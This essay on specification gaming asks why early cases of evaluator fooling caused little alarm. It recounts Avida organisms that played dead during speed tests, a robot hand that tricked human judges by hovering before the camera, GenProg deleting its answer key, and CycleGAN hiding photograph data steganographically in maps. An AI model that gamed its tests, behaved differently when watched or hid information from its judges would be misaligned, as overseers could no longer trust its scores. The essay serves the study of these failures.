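# How collections of specification-gaming anecdotes presented early evaluator fooling, and why it raised no alarm

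## Specification gaming, evaluators and alarm conditions

Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies the literal objective a designer gave a system without achieving what the designer intended. It can appear wherever a computer searches for behaviour that scores well on criteria a person wrote in advance. Researchers who evolve simulated creatures encountered it in the 1990s, and researchers who train game-playing programs and robots did so later. Some also encountered a narrower kind, in which a system scored well because the test program or human judge got a false reading of what it was doing.

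Most readers came across both kinds around 2018, in published collections of cases from many sources. The main ones were *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a paper by Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), and a list that Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at the AI company DeepMind, put online the same year.

### Fitness functions and reward functions

An evolutionary algorithm is loosely modeled on biological evolution. It starts with a population of candidate solutions, each stored as data that serves as a genome. It scores every candidate with a fitness function, an automatic measure that the experimenter writes. It then discards the low scorers, copies the high scorers with small random changes, and repeats the process. Lehman and colleagues suggest that for a legged robot, the obvious measure is the distance it walks before it falls. The algorithm then copies any candidate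 that covers ground, whether or not it walks. In simulations that Karl Sims ran in the early 1990s, these included tall, rigid creatures that moved by toppling over.

Some experiments in digital evolution have no explicit fitness function. The organisms are small programs that compete for processor time and memory, and the ones that copy themselves fastest take over. An experimenter can still add a test for staying in the population, so that selection depends partly on the test.

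Reinforcement learning trains one agent at a time. The agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number, the reward, from a formula or program called the reward function. Training adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. In the usual notation, training looks for the policy with the largest expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where r₁ is the reward at the first step and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the 2018 paper, gives the example of a household robot that earns reward for putting a mug in the sink and loses reward for breaking it.

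In both methods, the score is the only information the system gets about what the designer wants. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021), a brief for policymakers, splits the problem into three levels. The ideal specification is what the designer wants (the mug moved promptly, with nothing broken), the design specification is the formula the designer writes, and the revealed specification is what the system does. Specification gaming arises from differences between the ideal and design specifications, and people usually discover it by seeing what the system does.

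### The Lego brick

The standard worked example is a simulated robot arm that Popov, Heess and colleagues trained at DeepMind to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another (*Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, 2017). The arm had nine moving joints, three of them in the fingers, and 7.5 simulated seconds for each attempt.

When the researchers rewarded only a finished stack, the agent made no progress, because random movement almost never puts one brick on top of another. The usual remedy is to reward intermediate steps as well, which is called reward shaping. Popov and colleagues gave a reward of 0.125 for bringing the fingers to the first brick, 0.25 for grasping it and 1.0 for stacking it. Their program could not detect a grasp directly, so it checked whether the brick was at least 3 cm above the table. In their table of rewards, they wrote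 that this "is only possible if the arm is holding the brick".

But a program has to measure height from some point on the brick, and in one version of the reward the researchers had picked the wrong point. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, explain that the reward depended on the height of the brick's bottom face. Turn the brick upside down and its bottom face is on top. The agent flipped the brick, collected the reward and skipped the difficult business of lifting and aligning it. (The two accounts differ a little: the later one has the reward depend on height as such, while the 2017 table pays a fixed sum above a threshold. The mistake is the same either way.)

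Popov and colleagues described the flip in half a sentence, as one of several "unexpected failure cases" they met while designing the reward. In another, the agent held on to the brick and never stacked it, because letting go would have ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. These were ordinary engineering problems, and the team overcame them. The trained policies stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials from random starting positions.

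According to Krakovna and colleagues, a correct specification would have needed at least two more conditions: the top face of the brick has to be above the bottom face, and the bottom face has to line up with the top of the other brick. Either is easy to forget. They also point out that how one judges the flip depends on one's goal. For someone testing a learning algorithm, it is good news, because the algorithm found an efficient way to do what the formula rewarded. It is a failure only for someone who wants the bricks stacked, and the fault then lies in the formula.

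### Loopholes and false readings

An evaluator is whatever judges a system's behaviour. It may be a test program, a person, or a learned reward model. A reward model is a second program that learns from people's comparisons of short clips of behaviour to predict which behaviour they would prefer.

The evaluator in the Lego case worked correctly, since the bottom face was as high as the program recorded. The score was also accurate in the best-known case, a boat-racing game called CoastRunners, in which an agent trained at OpenAI circled a lagoon and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the race, but Dharna and colleagues recount that the agent scored on average 20 percent more than human players. Cases like these are ordinary loopholes, in which the designer chose a bad measure and the evaluator applied it correctly.

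Evaluator fooling is specification gaming in which the evaluator's reading is false. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of miniature test environments, contains artificial examples of both ordinary specification gaming and evaluator fooling. The first is a boat race with a misspecified reward. In the second, an agent is supposed to water tomatoes, but it can step onto a square with a bucket that alters its observations. Because the reward depends on those observations, it is then at its maximum whatever the state of the plants. In a real experiment, people judged a simulated hand from a single camera angle. The hand hovered between the camera and the object, and people thought it was holding the object.

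One way to tell a loophole from a fooled evaluator is to imagine a perfect instrument measuring the same thing. A perfect height gauge would still have rewarded the flipped brick, so that was a loophole. A second camera would have shown that the hand wasn't grasping the object, so in that case the evaluator was fooled. Some cases fit the test awkwardly. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot, meant to learn walking, that hooked its legs together and slid along the ground using a bug in the simulated physics. It did travel the measured distance in the simulation, so the test counts this as a loophole, but the score would badly mislead anyone who used it to predict how a physical robot would perform.

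Most researchers who classify these failures don't treat fooling an evaluator as a separate category. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) separates reward gaming, where the agent exploits a flaw in the reward, from reward tampering, where it interferes with the process that computes the reward. Tricking a learned reward model with specially crafted inputs counts as gaming, as does the boat's behavior. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) comes closer with input tampering, a category for manipulating what the reward function reads. Dharna and colleagues sort their cases by whether the agent exploited the objective or the environment, which puts the boat and the hovering hand in the same group, although they note that the hand shaped what its judges saw. A reader who learned the subject from these schemes could easily miss that a fooled judge is a different sort of problem.

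The difference between exploiting a loophole and fooling the evaluator matters most to people who rely on tests. When a system exploits a loophole, the score still accurately measures something, and anyone who works out what that is can see how it differs from the intended goal and choose a better measure. A false score from a fooled evaluator is harder to catch because the test that should have revealed the problem is what failed. Repeating the test gives the same wrong result, and a higher score may only mean that the system deceived the judge more thoroughly. Catching the error takes a different kind of check, and someone needs a reason to run it.

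Rudner and Toner similarly tell policymakers to worry less about simulated robots exploiting bugs, which engineers usually catch early, than about problems that do not show up in testing. They were thinking of slow harms, such as those of recommendation systems, but the same reasoning applies to systems that fool their evaluators. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), a mathematical study of systems trained on human feedback, describes an AI that manages someone's savings and reports gains while the savings shrink, which a person who sees only the reports may never find out.

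The hand earned more reward when people believed it was holding the object, so training strengthened whatever produced that belief. This is functional deception, which means causing false beliefs or readings in a way that selection or reward favoured, whether or not the system intends it.

### Alarm conditions, warning shots and two kinds of seriousness

An alarm condition is an observation that someone said in advance would justify greater concern about AI or a change of course. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist quoted by a commenter under *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, argued after Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023 that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Stating the condition in advance matters because one person may see a warning where another sees a minor bug that a patch will fix, and without a prior commitment nothing settles which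 of them is right. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* proposes agreeing beforehand that a particular event would count as a tipping point for action.

A warning shot usually means an event short of catastrophe that shows a danger clearly enough to prompt a response. The Effective Altruism Forum's topic page, *Warning shot*, instead reserves the term for a global catastrophe that makes people more careful about worse ones, and calls lesser events warning signs. A related term, the fire alarm, comes from a much-discussed essay by the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Grace (2021) reads him as claiming that no development in AI will make it common knowledge that worrying openly is socially acceptable and not embarrassing. An event can meet an alarm condition without working as a warning shot, or the reverse, because the first depends on what people wrote down earlier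 and the second on what they do afterwards.

The harm an event does is also separate from the evidence it gives about future systems. The flipped brick harmed nobody, but it might still be informative. Krakovna and colleagues argue that a better learning algorithm can find an intricate way around a slightly wrong specification that a weaker one would miss. On that view, the problem grows as systems improve, and a harmless case is an early example of it.

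People do not reliably respond to evidence of this sort. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* compares the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier, with attacks on the Ukrainian power grid. The pipeline attack caused no physical damage, but it led to petrol queues and White House involvement. The grid attacks were technically more sophisticated but left little impression outside the security community. Even great harm may not persuade sceptics. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* cites a study in which they would raise their estimate of the risk only from 0.10% to 0.25% after incidents that killed 100,000 people or did over $10 billion of damage.

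Gwern's remark about near misses also applies here. One observer treats a near miss as evidence of danger, while another looks only at the harm it caused and, seeing none, concludes that the danger is overblown.

### What needs explaining

The early cases of evaluator fooling did practically no harm, so any alarm would have had to rest on what they showed. It may be only partly true that they raised no alarm, since the collections made serious claims about safety as well as telling funny stories, and a few readers did take the cases as warnings. There are five candidate explanations for the lack of alarm, and several could hold at once for different readers.

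- Amusing framing. Framing is the wording, headings, grouping and stated purpose with which a source presents a case. These stories had long gone round research groups and conference talks as comic relief, and perhaps readers took them in that spirit. If so, people who met the same case in a sober setting should have worried more.
- Low stakes. The systems were simulated creatures, toy programs and game players. This predicts more alarm once the same behaviour appears in software that people depend on.
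- No intent. Evolution has no foresight, and Dharna and colleagues say of some game-playing agents that they "did not know that this behavior was undesirable". Perhaps people reserve alarm for systems that seem to mean it.
- No stated condition to meet. If nobody had written down beforehand that a fooled evaluator would be grounds for concern, there was no agreed line for the cases to cross. The obvious check is to look for such statements, including in discussions of the treacherous turn, Nick Bostrom's term for an AI that behaves well until it is safe to stop.
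- Already expected. The people most inclined to worry had predicted this kind of thing. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes a learning system as having an "adversarial relationship with its reward function", and *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) warns that "a supervisor may be deceived". An event that someone fully predicted gives that person no reason to change their mind, so these readers would have used the cases as illustrations and gone on worrying exactly as much as before.

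## Four systems that fooled the tests that judged them

Retellings of a sentence or two leave out some of the details needed to judge whether any of those explanations holds up. For four cases of evaluator fooling, we have accounts from the people who ran the experiments. Charles Ofria's digital organisms stopped copying themselves whenever he tested how fast they could do it. A simulated robot hand at OpenAI appeared to grasp an object when it wasn't doing so. GenProg, a tool that repairs faulty software, produced a candidate program that deleted the answer key. A pair of neural networks that turned aerial photographs into maps and back hid details of the photographs in the maps. The robot hand fooled human evaluators, while the other three systems fooled automatic scoring.

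### Organisms that played dead

Ofria, a computer scientist at Michigan State University, was working with Avida, a virtual world of self-copying programs called organisms. When an organism does small computing tasks with the numbers it receives as input, Avida runs its code faster, which lets it copy itself faster.

In *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates*, Wilke, Wang, Ofria and colleagues (2001) predicted that the fastest replicators would not always win when mutations are frequent. Caltech, where some of the team worked, explained the idea in terms of peaks. A group of fast replicators may sit on a high, narrow peak, where almost any mutation causes a steep fall. A slower group may sit on a lower, broader peak, where most mutants do about as well as their parents. If mutations are frequent enough, the group on the lower peak does better on average. To test this, Wilke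 and colleagues bred 40 pairs of populations from 40 different ancestors and gave one population in each pair four times the mutation rate of the other. The results confirmed the prediction, and they called the effect "survival of the flattest".

Ofria therefore had to separate two advantages. An organism could do well because it performed tasks and ran faster, or because mutations did it little harm. If he could hold speed fixed, any remaining adaptation would have to be robustness to mutation.

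Lehman and colleagues report that his procedure stopped the system after every mutation and timed how fast the mutant copied itself in a separate test environment. It deleted any mutant that was faster than its parent and left the others in the population, so replication rates should never have improved.

Replication rates didn't rise for a while, then began to climb. After some confusion, Ofria found that he had been supplying the same input numbers in every test, and that organisms had evolved that stopped replicating when they received those numbers. They appeared unable to replicate in the test, and they passed because the rule deleted only mutants that were faster than their parents. In the main population, where the inputs varied, the same organisms replicated faster than their ancestors had.

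Carl Zimmer had already told the story in his Discover magazine article *Testing Darwin* (2005). In his version, the organisms played dead by not processing numbers while Ofria tested them. This differs slightly from the later account, in which they stopped replicating, but either behaviour would have worked. An organism that ignores its numbers gets no speed bonus, so it looks no faster than its parent.

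Ofria first changed the test so that its inputs came from the same random distribution as those in the normal environment, so the organisms could no longer tell the two apart. This helped, but replication rates kept rising. The organisms now performed the tasks that sped up their replication only some of the time, at random. One that did a task half the time had an even chance of skipping it during the test and could do it later in the population.

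A simplified calculation (not Ofria's own) makes it clear why randomising the inputs helped and why it wasn't enough. Suppose a mutant does the task with probability p, both in the test and afterwards, and that the two occasions are independent. The system deletes it if it does the task in the test, so it survives with probability 1 − p. It then does the task in the population with probability p. The share of such mutants that pass the test and go on to do the task is

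p(1 − p).

A mutant that always does the task (p = 1) never survives, and one that never does it (p = 0) gains nothing. The share is 0.09 at p = 0.1 or p = 0.9, and it peaks at 0.25 when p = 0.5. An organism that can recognise the test, however, can never do the task in the test and always do it afterwards, which raises the share to 1. Randomising the inputs cut the best available share from 1 to 0.25, which is a real improvement, but 0.25 is still plenty for natural selection to work with.

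Repeating the test would have helped only after the inputs were random, because repetition does nothing against organisms that recognise the test. With n independent tests the share becomes p(1 − p)ⁿ, which is largest when p = 1/(n + 1). The maximum falls to about 0.15 with two tests and about 0.035 with ten. The calculation leaves out a good deal, including what happened to a survivor's descendants, which faced no further test until they mutated again.

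In the fix that finally worked, the system tracked replication rates along each lineage and eliminated, in real time, any organism that would otherwise have out-replicated its ancestors. Lehman and colleagues don't explain why this succeeded where the random inputs had failed. Presumably it succeeded because the system now measured the organisms in the place where their speed mattered, so there was no separate test for them to recognise or pass by luck.

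Nobody involved seems to have treated the episode as ominous. It was an obstacle in an experiment about something else, and the team got past it and published in *Nature*. Zimmer used it in his article to illustrate how organisms keep evolving despite controls that look unbreakable. Nobody made the kind of connection to AI risk found in *Treacherous turns in the wild* (Muehlhauser, 2021) until much later.

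### The hand in front of the camera

The robot hand came out of an attempt to do without hand-written reward functions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), a collaboration between OpenAI and DeepMind, describes a method for training agents on tasks that people can recognise but can't easily put into a formula, such as a backflip. The method trains the agent and a reward model at the same time. A person picks the better of two clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long. The reward model learns to predict these choices, and its predictions supply the agent's reward.

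The link between the choices and the reward is a short formula. Let R(A) be the sum of the predicted rewards over clip A, and R(B) the same for clip B. The model's estimate of the probability that the person prefers A is

exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)).

If the two sums are equal, this is one half. If A is ahead by 1 it is about 0.73, and if A is ahead by 3 it is about 0.95. Training adjusts the reward model until its estimates fit the choices that people made. (Chess ratings work in much the same way: the difference between two players' ratings is an estimate of who will win.)

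The method needed little human feedback. Teaching the backflip took about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time. On eight standard simulated-robot tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the true reward.

The hand does not appear in the paper. Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and Alex Ray first described it in *Learning from human preferences* (2017), an announcement on OpenAI's website. Under the heading "Challenges", they warned that in some domains the system can produce "policies that trick the evaluators". A robot meant to grasp items had instead placed its manipulator between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. They included an animation of the behaviour but did not say how they had noticed it, how many training runs had ended this way, or who the judges were.

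This behaviour could begin by chance. Early in training the agent moves at random, and the hand sometimes happens to cover the object in the picture. To someone watching a flat image for a second or two, that looks like progress, so the person picks that clip. The reward model learns to score such positions highly, the agent learns to reach them, and the next clips contain more of them. Christiano and colleagues' instructions to contractors on their other robot tasks included the line "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip." This is sensible advice, but an evaluator who follows it can judge only what the picture shows.

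The researchers allowed for judges' errors by assuming a 10% chance that a person answers at random, which limits how much any one choice can affect the reward model. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over several hundred comparisons, but a camera angle that makes hovering look like grasping misleads every judge in the same direction, so more comparisons only reinforce the error.

They also kept asking people for comparisons throughout training, to correct agents that exploited a faulty reward model. When they collected all the comparisons at the start instead, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and its rallies went on indefinitely. New comparisons can correct this because a person who sees the endless rally can mark it down. Krakovna and colleagues likewise recommend additional feedback where an agent exploits inaccuracies in the reward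 model. More feedback would not have helped with the hand as long as the camera stayed where it was, because the reward model had correctly learned people's judgments and those judgments were wrong.

To fix this, the team drew thick white lines in the scene so that the human judges could estimate depth. OpenAI was careful to say only that this dealt with "this particular problem". The lines exposed one illusion in one task, and whoever ran the next task would have to anticipate its illusions.

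OpenAI, which first published the case of the hand, presented it as a limitation of a promising technique that it hoped would make AI safer. The announcement's opening line describes learning from people as a step towards safe AI. Just before describing the hand, Amodei, Christiano and Ray warned that the method can do no better than the judge's "intuition about what behaviors look correct". The Register's *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer* (2017), a news report from the same day, quoted that caveat and added Amodei's remark that the results were so far limited to very simple environments.

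### The deleted answer key

GenProg (2009) uses an evolutionary algorithm to repair software. The user supplies a buggy program and a set of tests, at least one of which the program fails. An altered version's fitness score is usually the number of tests it passes, and GenProg stops when a version passes them all. GenProg's creators looked back on it in *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) and judged that many of their original design decisions had mattered less than showing that non-trivial bugs could be repaired automatically.

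Lehman and colleagues trace the deleted files to a project on assembly code, the instructions that a processor carries out almost directly. *Automated Program Repair through the Evolution of Assembly Code* (Schulte, Forrest and Weimer, 2010) describes the method. In these experiments, a candidate program scored higher the more closely its output matched the correct output, which the researchers had stored in text files.

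After several generations, many candidates suddenly received perfect scores. The researchers inspected the programs by hand and found that they were plainly still broken. While running, one candidate had deleted all the files that held the correct output. With those files gone, the test function gave perfect scores to that candidate and to its peers, which had done nothing unusual.

This makes the case different from Ofria's. His organisms improved their evasion over many generations, and each improvement gave an organism an advantage over its neighbours. Deleting the files gave a candidate no lead over peers that received the same perfect score. One chance edit is enough to explain the deletion, so the case is better evidence of a fragile test than of a system getting steadily better at beating one.

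Westley Weimer, one of GenProg's creators, told the story in a conference keynote, *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms* (slides in Weimer, 2013). He introduced this part of the talk as "the fun part". His slides summarised GenProg's repair as "delete trusted-output.txt, output nothing", with the old programmers' proverb "Garbage In, Garbage Out" beneath it. He compared automated program repair to a whiny child who complains that you only said to get into the bathtub and never mentioned washing.

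His other examples include both ordinary loopholes and a false reading. Engineers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory tested GenProg on a sorting program by checking whether the output was in order, and GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list. A small web server had a security hole in the function that receives data from users. None of the team's five tests protected that function, and GenProg closed the hole by removing it. With a sixth test, GenProg produced a good repair. These are loopholes because an empty list isn't out of order and the server really did pass its tests. But when GenProg worked on PHP, a widely used programming language, two pieces of test software interpreted an error code differently. A program that crashed every time therefore registered as having passed, which was a false reading like the one from the deleted files.

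Some of the side effects reached beyond the experiment. According to Weimer, GenProg had created programs that shut down the command shell that launched them, and programs that used up memory until the operating system started killing processes, sometimes including GenProg itself. Others sent developers so many emails that Amazon, whose computers the team was renting, warned the team that they looked like spammers.

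Researchers responded by containing the candidate programs and writing better tests. In later work on repairing programs on smartphones, Schulte, DiLorenzo and colleagues concluded that "Sandboxing is crucial", meaning that each candidate should run in a closed-off space where it can't damage anything else. Weimer proposed that anyone who writes a test for automatic repair should first ask whether an empty program could pass it, or one that loops forever, or one that always crashes. He also gave a formula in which the quality of a repair is the lower of the quality of the technique and the quality of the test suite. Lehman and colleagues report that changing the fitness function or forbidding certain behaviours eventually dealt with the tricks they recount and produced properly repaired programs.

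Weimer was plainly entertained by all this, but he also drew a serious conclusion. One of his slides reads "Currently, we trust the test suppliers", and he went on to ask his field to measure or improve its test suites. He was worried about software quality, not AI, and nothing in the talk suggests that he saw a connection between the two.

### The photograph inside the map

CycleGAN, a 2017 method, learns to turn one kind of picture into another without training on matched pairs. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 street maps. (Steganography means hiding a message inside something that looks innocent.) One network, F, turns a photograph x into a map Fx, and a second, G, turns a map y into a photograph Gy.

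Two automatic judges score the networks. The first consists of discriminators, networks that learn to tell generated images from real ones, so that F does well only if its maps look like real maps. The second is a formula called the cyclic consistency loss,

‖GFx − x‖ + ‖FGy − y‖,

which measures how far a picture has changed after going through both networks and back. Training tries to make this small. The hope is that G can rebuild the photograph only if the map is a faithful one, with roads where the roads are and parks where the parks are.

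A map contains less information than a photograph. It doesn't record the colour of roofs or the position of every tree, so many different photographs correspond to the same map. If F drew only what a map normally shows, G would often fill in the missing details incorrectly, and the loss would stay high.

Chu and colleagues noticed that the reconstructions were too good. In one photograph, a white roof had a pattern of black dots. The generated map showed the same spot as solid grey, yet the dots reappeared in the reconstructed photograph. They saw the same thing with nearly every photograph they tried and with other sets of images.

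To find where the information was, the researchers used an image-processing technique that exaggerates small differences between neighbouring pixels. It revealed fine variation throughout areas of the generated map that had looked blank. They processed a real map the same way for comparison, and the generated one did appear to carry an extra signal.

They then damaged the signal on purpose by adding random noise to the generated maps, and measured how much the reconstruction changed, averaged over 50 photographs. The change nearly reached its maximum with noise of only 3 of the 256 levels each colour value can take, which is too faint for people to see. Even saving the map as a compressed JPEG destroyed the reconstruction. Smoother noise, which shifts neighbouring pixels together, did little harm. So most of the information about the photograph lay in faint, fine-grained variation rather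 than in the features a person would recognise as a map.

In another experiment, the researchers tried to work out how the maps encoded photographs. They edited a tree into a photograph of a grass field, ran it through F, and recorded how the map changed. They did the same with a tree in a different place. When they added both changes to the original map, G produced a photograph with both trees in it. The change in the map spread well beyond the place where the tree stood. But adding the same change to an unrelated map did not reliably produce a tree, and sometimes it left artefacts.

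Chu and colleagues could also start from almost any map and adjust its pixels little by little until G produced a photograph of their choice. The finished map looked the same as the original. Such inputs are called adversarial examples. Training F to reduce the loss involves nearly the same calculation, so they thought it "nearly certain" that F learns to make adversarial examples during training. G seemed to adapt too, because the changes needed to steer it became smaller as training went on.

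Of the two judges, the networks more plausibly fooled the discriminator than the loss. The loss was accurate, because the reconstruction really was close to the original, and a perfect measure would have given the same result. If the loss had been the only judge, this would be a loophole, since the designers wanted a faithful map but measured something that a hidden message could also achieve. But the discriminator was meant to tell generated maps from real ones, and it accepted maps containing a signal that real maps lack. A perfect discriminator would have caught it. The case therefore belongs with the others, though it fits less neatly than the hand does.

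Chu and colleagues proposed giving the map a fourth channel, alongside the three that hold its colours, to carry the missing information openly, but they left the experiment for later. They wrote that the loss should be changed in serious applications, because an attacker could make the network produce an image of the attacker's choosing. They also advised caution with any training objective that chains neural networks together, because one network may exploit the weaknesses of another.

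This team's tone falls between those of the other teams. The title is a joke, and the abstract calls the behaviour "intriguing". They put "cheat" in quotation marks and argued that the result is less surprising than it first seems, because a perfect one-to-one match between photographs and maps is impossible. The paper's warnings concern security and image quality.

### Compared with ordinary loopholes

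The toppling creatures and the circling boat differ from these four systems because their scores were accurate. Karl Sims scored his creatures by their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds, and a tall creature that falls over, perhaps with a somersault at the end, does move fast. He fixed this by giving each creature time to settle before scoring started. In OpenAI's boat race, the reward for hitting targets along the track was meant to guide the boat round the course, and the circling boat did hit them. Anyone who watched either system for a few seconds could see what the measure had left out. Watching didn't help with the hand, because the hand was already being judged by people watching it, and it helped little with a signal too faint to see. Where the experimenters described how they found out, the clue came from outside the test: replication rates that rose in the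 main population, programs that turned out on inspection to be broken, and black dots that came back from a plain grey roof.

### What case reports can establish

These four cases show that a system can mislead its evaluator without being at all sophisticated. One well-documented case is enough to show that this is possible, and after Ofria's experiment with Avida it would be hard to argue that only a very capable system could behave one way under test and another way outside it. In another Avida study that Lehman and colleagues describe, the ancestral organism was a program of only about 50 instructions.

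The evidence is better for some cases than for others. Chu and colleagues measured the effect they reported, and others can repeat the measurements. The only evidence for the hand is a few sentences and an animation. Weimer co-wrote both accounts of the deleted files, so they are not independent. The fullest version of Ofria's story appeared 17 years after the research, though Zimmer's article makes it unlikely that Ofria or anyone else later reshaped it to suit an argument about AI.

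These cases don't show how often evaluators get fooled. Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes on mailing lists for digital evolution researchers, received 90 submissions, and published 32 as what they called a "greatest hits" collection. Most of the 32 don't involve a fooled evaluator, and some are pleasant surprises, such as an evolved table that someone built and used for almost two decades. No one knows how many experiments the contributors ran in which nothing of the kind happened, so no one can calculate a rate.

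It isn't clear whether the collection overstates or understates how common the problem is. People remember striking failures and send them in, while uneventful runs go unrecorded, which makes the problem look more common than it is. But scientific papers usually report only the final, successful version of an experiment, so many failures never become public. Evaluator fooling can also go unreported because an experimenter whose test was completely fooled wouldn't know there was anything to report.

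Lehman and colleagues concluded from the number and variety of their anecdotes that surprise is common in digital evolution. They work in the field and may well be right. They also suggested a survey to measure how often researchers are surprised, but acknowledged that its results would still depend on what researchers chose to report.

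## How the collections described the cases

Lehman and colleagues trace their paper to a suggestion that Elizabeth Ostrowski made in Michigan State University's digital evolution laboratory more than ten years earlier. Everyone whose story the organisers accepted became a co-author, including Ofria, Weimer, Schulte and Sims, whose mishaps the paper recounts. Much of its humour comes from people telling embarrassing stories about themselves.

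### An argument about biology

Lehman and colleagues wrote mainly to answer people, especially biologists, who dismiss digital evolution because "it is only a simulation". Anyone who believes that a program can return only what its programmer put in has no reason to expect surprises from one. Lehman and colleagues reply that many programs have results nobody can work out without running them. They offer the anecdotes as evidence that an evolving population does produce things its designer never thought of. Researchers had used the same stories in arguments with sceptical colleagues and reviewers, but Lehman and colleagues felt that such arguments "lack teeth" while the stories existed only by word of mouth.

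This aim affected what made a good story. The paper uses a standard definition of creativity, which requires an invention to be new and to work. Cheating can meet that definition. For example, when an organism stops copying itself during a speed test, its behavior is new and it works, so it counts as a success for the purposes of this argument.

The final version sorts its 32 anecdotes into four categories. In the first, misspecified fitness functions, the fitness function did not measure what the experimenter wanted. In the second, unintended debugging, the evolved solution exploits a fault in the software or hardware. The other two have little to do with gaming. The third holds valid solutions that exceeded expectations. For example, researchers had thought a six-legged robot could not walk without its feet touching the ground, but the simulated robot flipped onto its back and walked on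 its elbows. The fourth holds parallels with living things, such as digital parasites that ran their neighbours' copying code because they had none of their own.

Ofria's case is in the first category, under the title "Learning to Play Dumb on the Test". The category fits it badly, because Ofria had chosen the right measure but the test gave a false figure for it. Lehman and colleagues introduce the case as similar to the one before it, in which Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune evolved neural networks that were supposed to learn which foods were poisonous. The experimenters had always presented food and poison in turn, so networks evolved that ignored the food and alternated their answers.

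Randomising the order easily solved that problem, but randomising Ofria's inputs did not stop his organisms from passing the test by chance. The comparison was meant to show that both systems exploited a pattern the experimenter had left in by accident. It does not draw attention to the fact that the networks gave the right answers while the organisms looked slower than they were.

The deleted answer key is in the same category, in a passage headed "Creative Program Repair". It comes between two loopholes. In the first, an empty list passed a sorting test. In the second, programs slept forever because the fitness function limited only their processor use.

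Lehman and colleagues put a case of outright deception among the "legitimate solutions", along with the elbow-walker. Mitri and colleagues had evolved small wheeled robots that looked for food, avoided poison and could signal with a blue light. When some robots came to treat blue as a sign of food, competitors evolved to light up beside the poison. In other runs, robots that had found the food drove behind it, where rivals couldn't see their lights. This isn't evaluator fooling, because the robots misled one another and the experimenters' scores were right. Lehman and colleagues conclude that a simple light had "revealed surprisingly rich evolutionary potential". A biologist wouldn't find that odd, since many animals deceive one another.

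### Comic titles and sober advice

Lehman and colleagues present the cases as comedy, starting with titles such as "Why Walk When You Can Somersault?" and "Tic-tac-toe Memory Bomb". (The bomb was a move so far away on an infinite board that opposing programs ran out of memory and crashed.) They say that the stories had provided "laughs" in research groups. They call GenProg's tricks "creative mischief" and the candidate that deleted the files "rogue", and they end the sentence about the deletion with an exclamation mark. They write that Ofria "eventually won the fight against these clever organisms".

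Some of the stories are told as jokes. In one, William Punch's team used an evolutionary algorithm to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms for a group of physicists, and it put every atom at the same point. The physicists asked why the algorithm had violated the laws of physics, and the team asked why the physicists' model allowed it. The physicists patched the model, got another impossible result and ended the collaboration. The paper suggests that they may have wanted a problem solver, not an "edge case detector".

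The stories are told from the point of view of the baffled researcher, with the explanation held back, so that the reader shares the surprise. People who already know an answer tend to think they would have seen it coming, and Lehman and colleagues ask readers to allow for this hindsight bias. Telling the stories this way also makes each case a puzzle with a solution. Many of the anecdotes about flaws end with the researcher fixing them, so someone who reads a couple of dozen sees researchers succeed repeatedly.

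"The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution" follows one worrying case with the good that came of it. In 1997, Robert Feldt tried to evolve software that would stop an aircraft smoothly as it landed on a carrier. Solutions with nearly perfect scores appeared almost at once. They worked by creating forces too large for the computer to store, so the number rolled over to zero and an enormous braking force scored as a gentle landing. The paper calls this "an exceedingly poor solution to the actual problem", then explains that Feldt's experience led to early work in what became search-based software engineering, a field that uses evolutionary methods to find bugs.

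The discussion at the end of the final version is much more sober. Lehman and colleagues advise practitioners to be less confident that they can write a robust fitness function. They say this matters most in safety-critical applications, and that anyone using digital evolution in the real world should supervise it carefully. They recommend an "adversarial mindset", in which the experimenter looks for ways an agent could exploit harmless-looking design decisions, and they suggest regularly watching what simulated solutions do. They also connect the anecdotes to AI safety, as further examples of how hard it is to foresee what behaviour an incentive will encourage. They think digital evolution might even give people who want to design safer reward functions something to practise on.

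Watching the solutions helps more with loopholes than with fooled evaluators. The adversarial mindset is more useful for fooled evaluators, because it could lead an experimenter to ask whether a system can tell when it is being tested. The paper doesn't raise that question or single out the cases in which a test gave a false reading.

Much of the advice was also missing from an earlier version of the paper, which has 27 anecdotes and calls the first category "selection gone wild". There, Lehman and colleagues already link the cases to AI safety, which they call a "nascent" field, but they don't list lessons for practitioners. In the final version, they support the point about real-world supervision with a paper Lehman wrote in 2019, so the March 2018 preprint can't have contained that passage in its present form. They also gave the first category a plainer name, closer to the language of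 AI safety researchers. Early readers of the preprint got a lighter text than the one *Artificial Life* published in 2020.

"Harmless curiosity" is therefore about half right as a description of this paper. The paper deliberately presented the cases as curiosities, for reasons that had little to do with AI risk. But it never claimed that the underlying problem was harmless, and its final version warned about it.

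### The lists that came before Krakovna's

Lehman and colleagues' stories came from the people who had run the experiments. Krakovna (2018), in *Specification gaming examples in AI*, drew on lists that others had made and thanked Gwern Branwen, Catherine Olsson and Alex Irpan.

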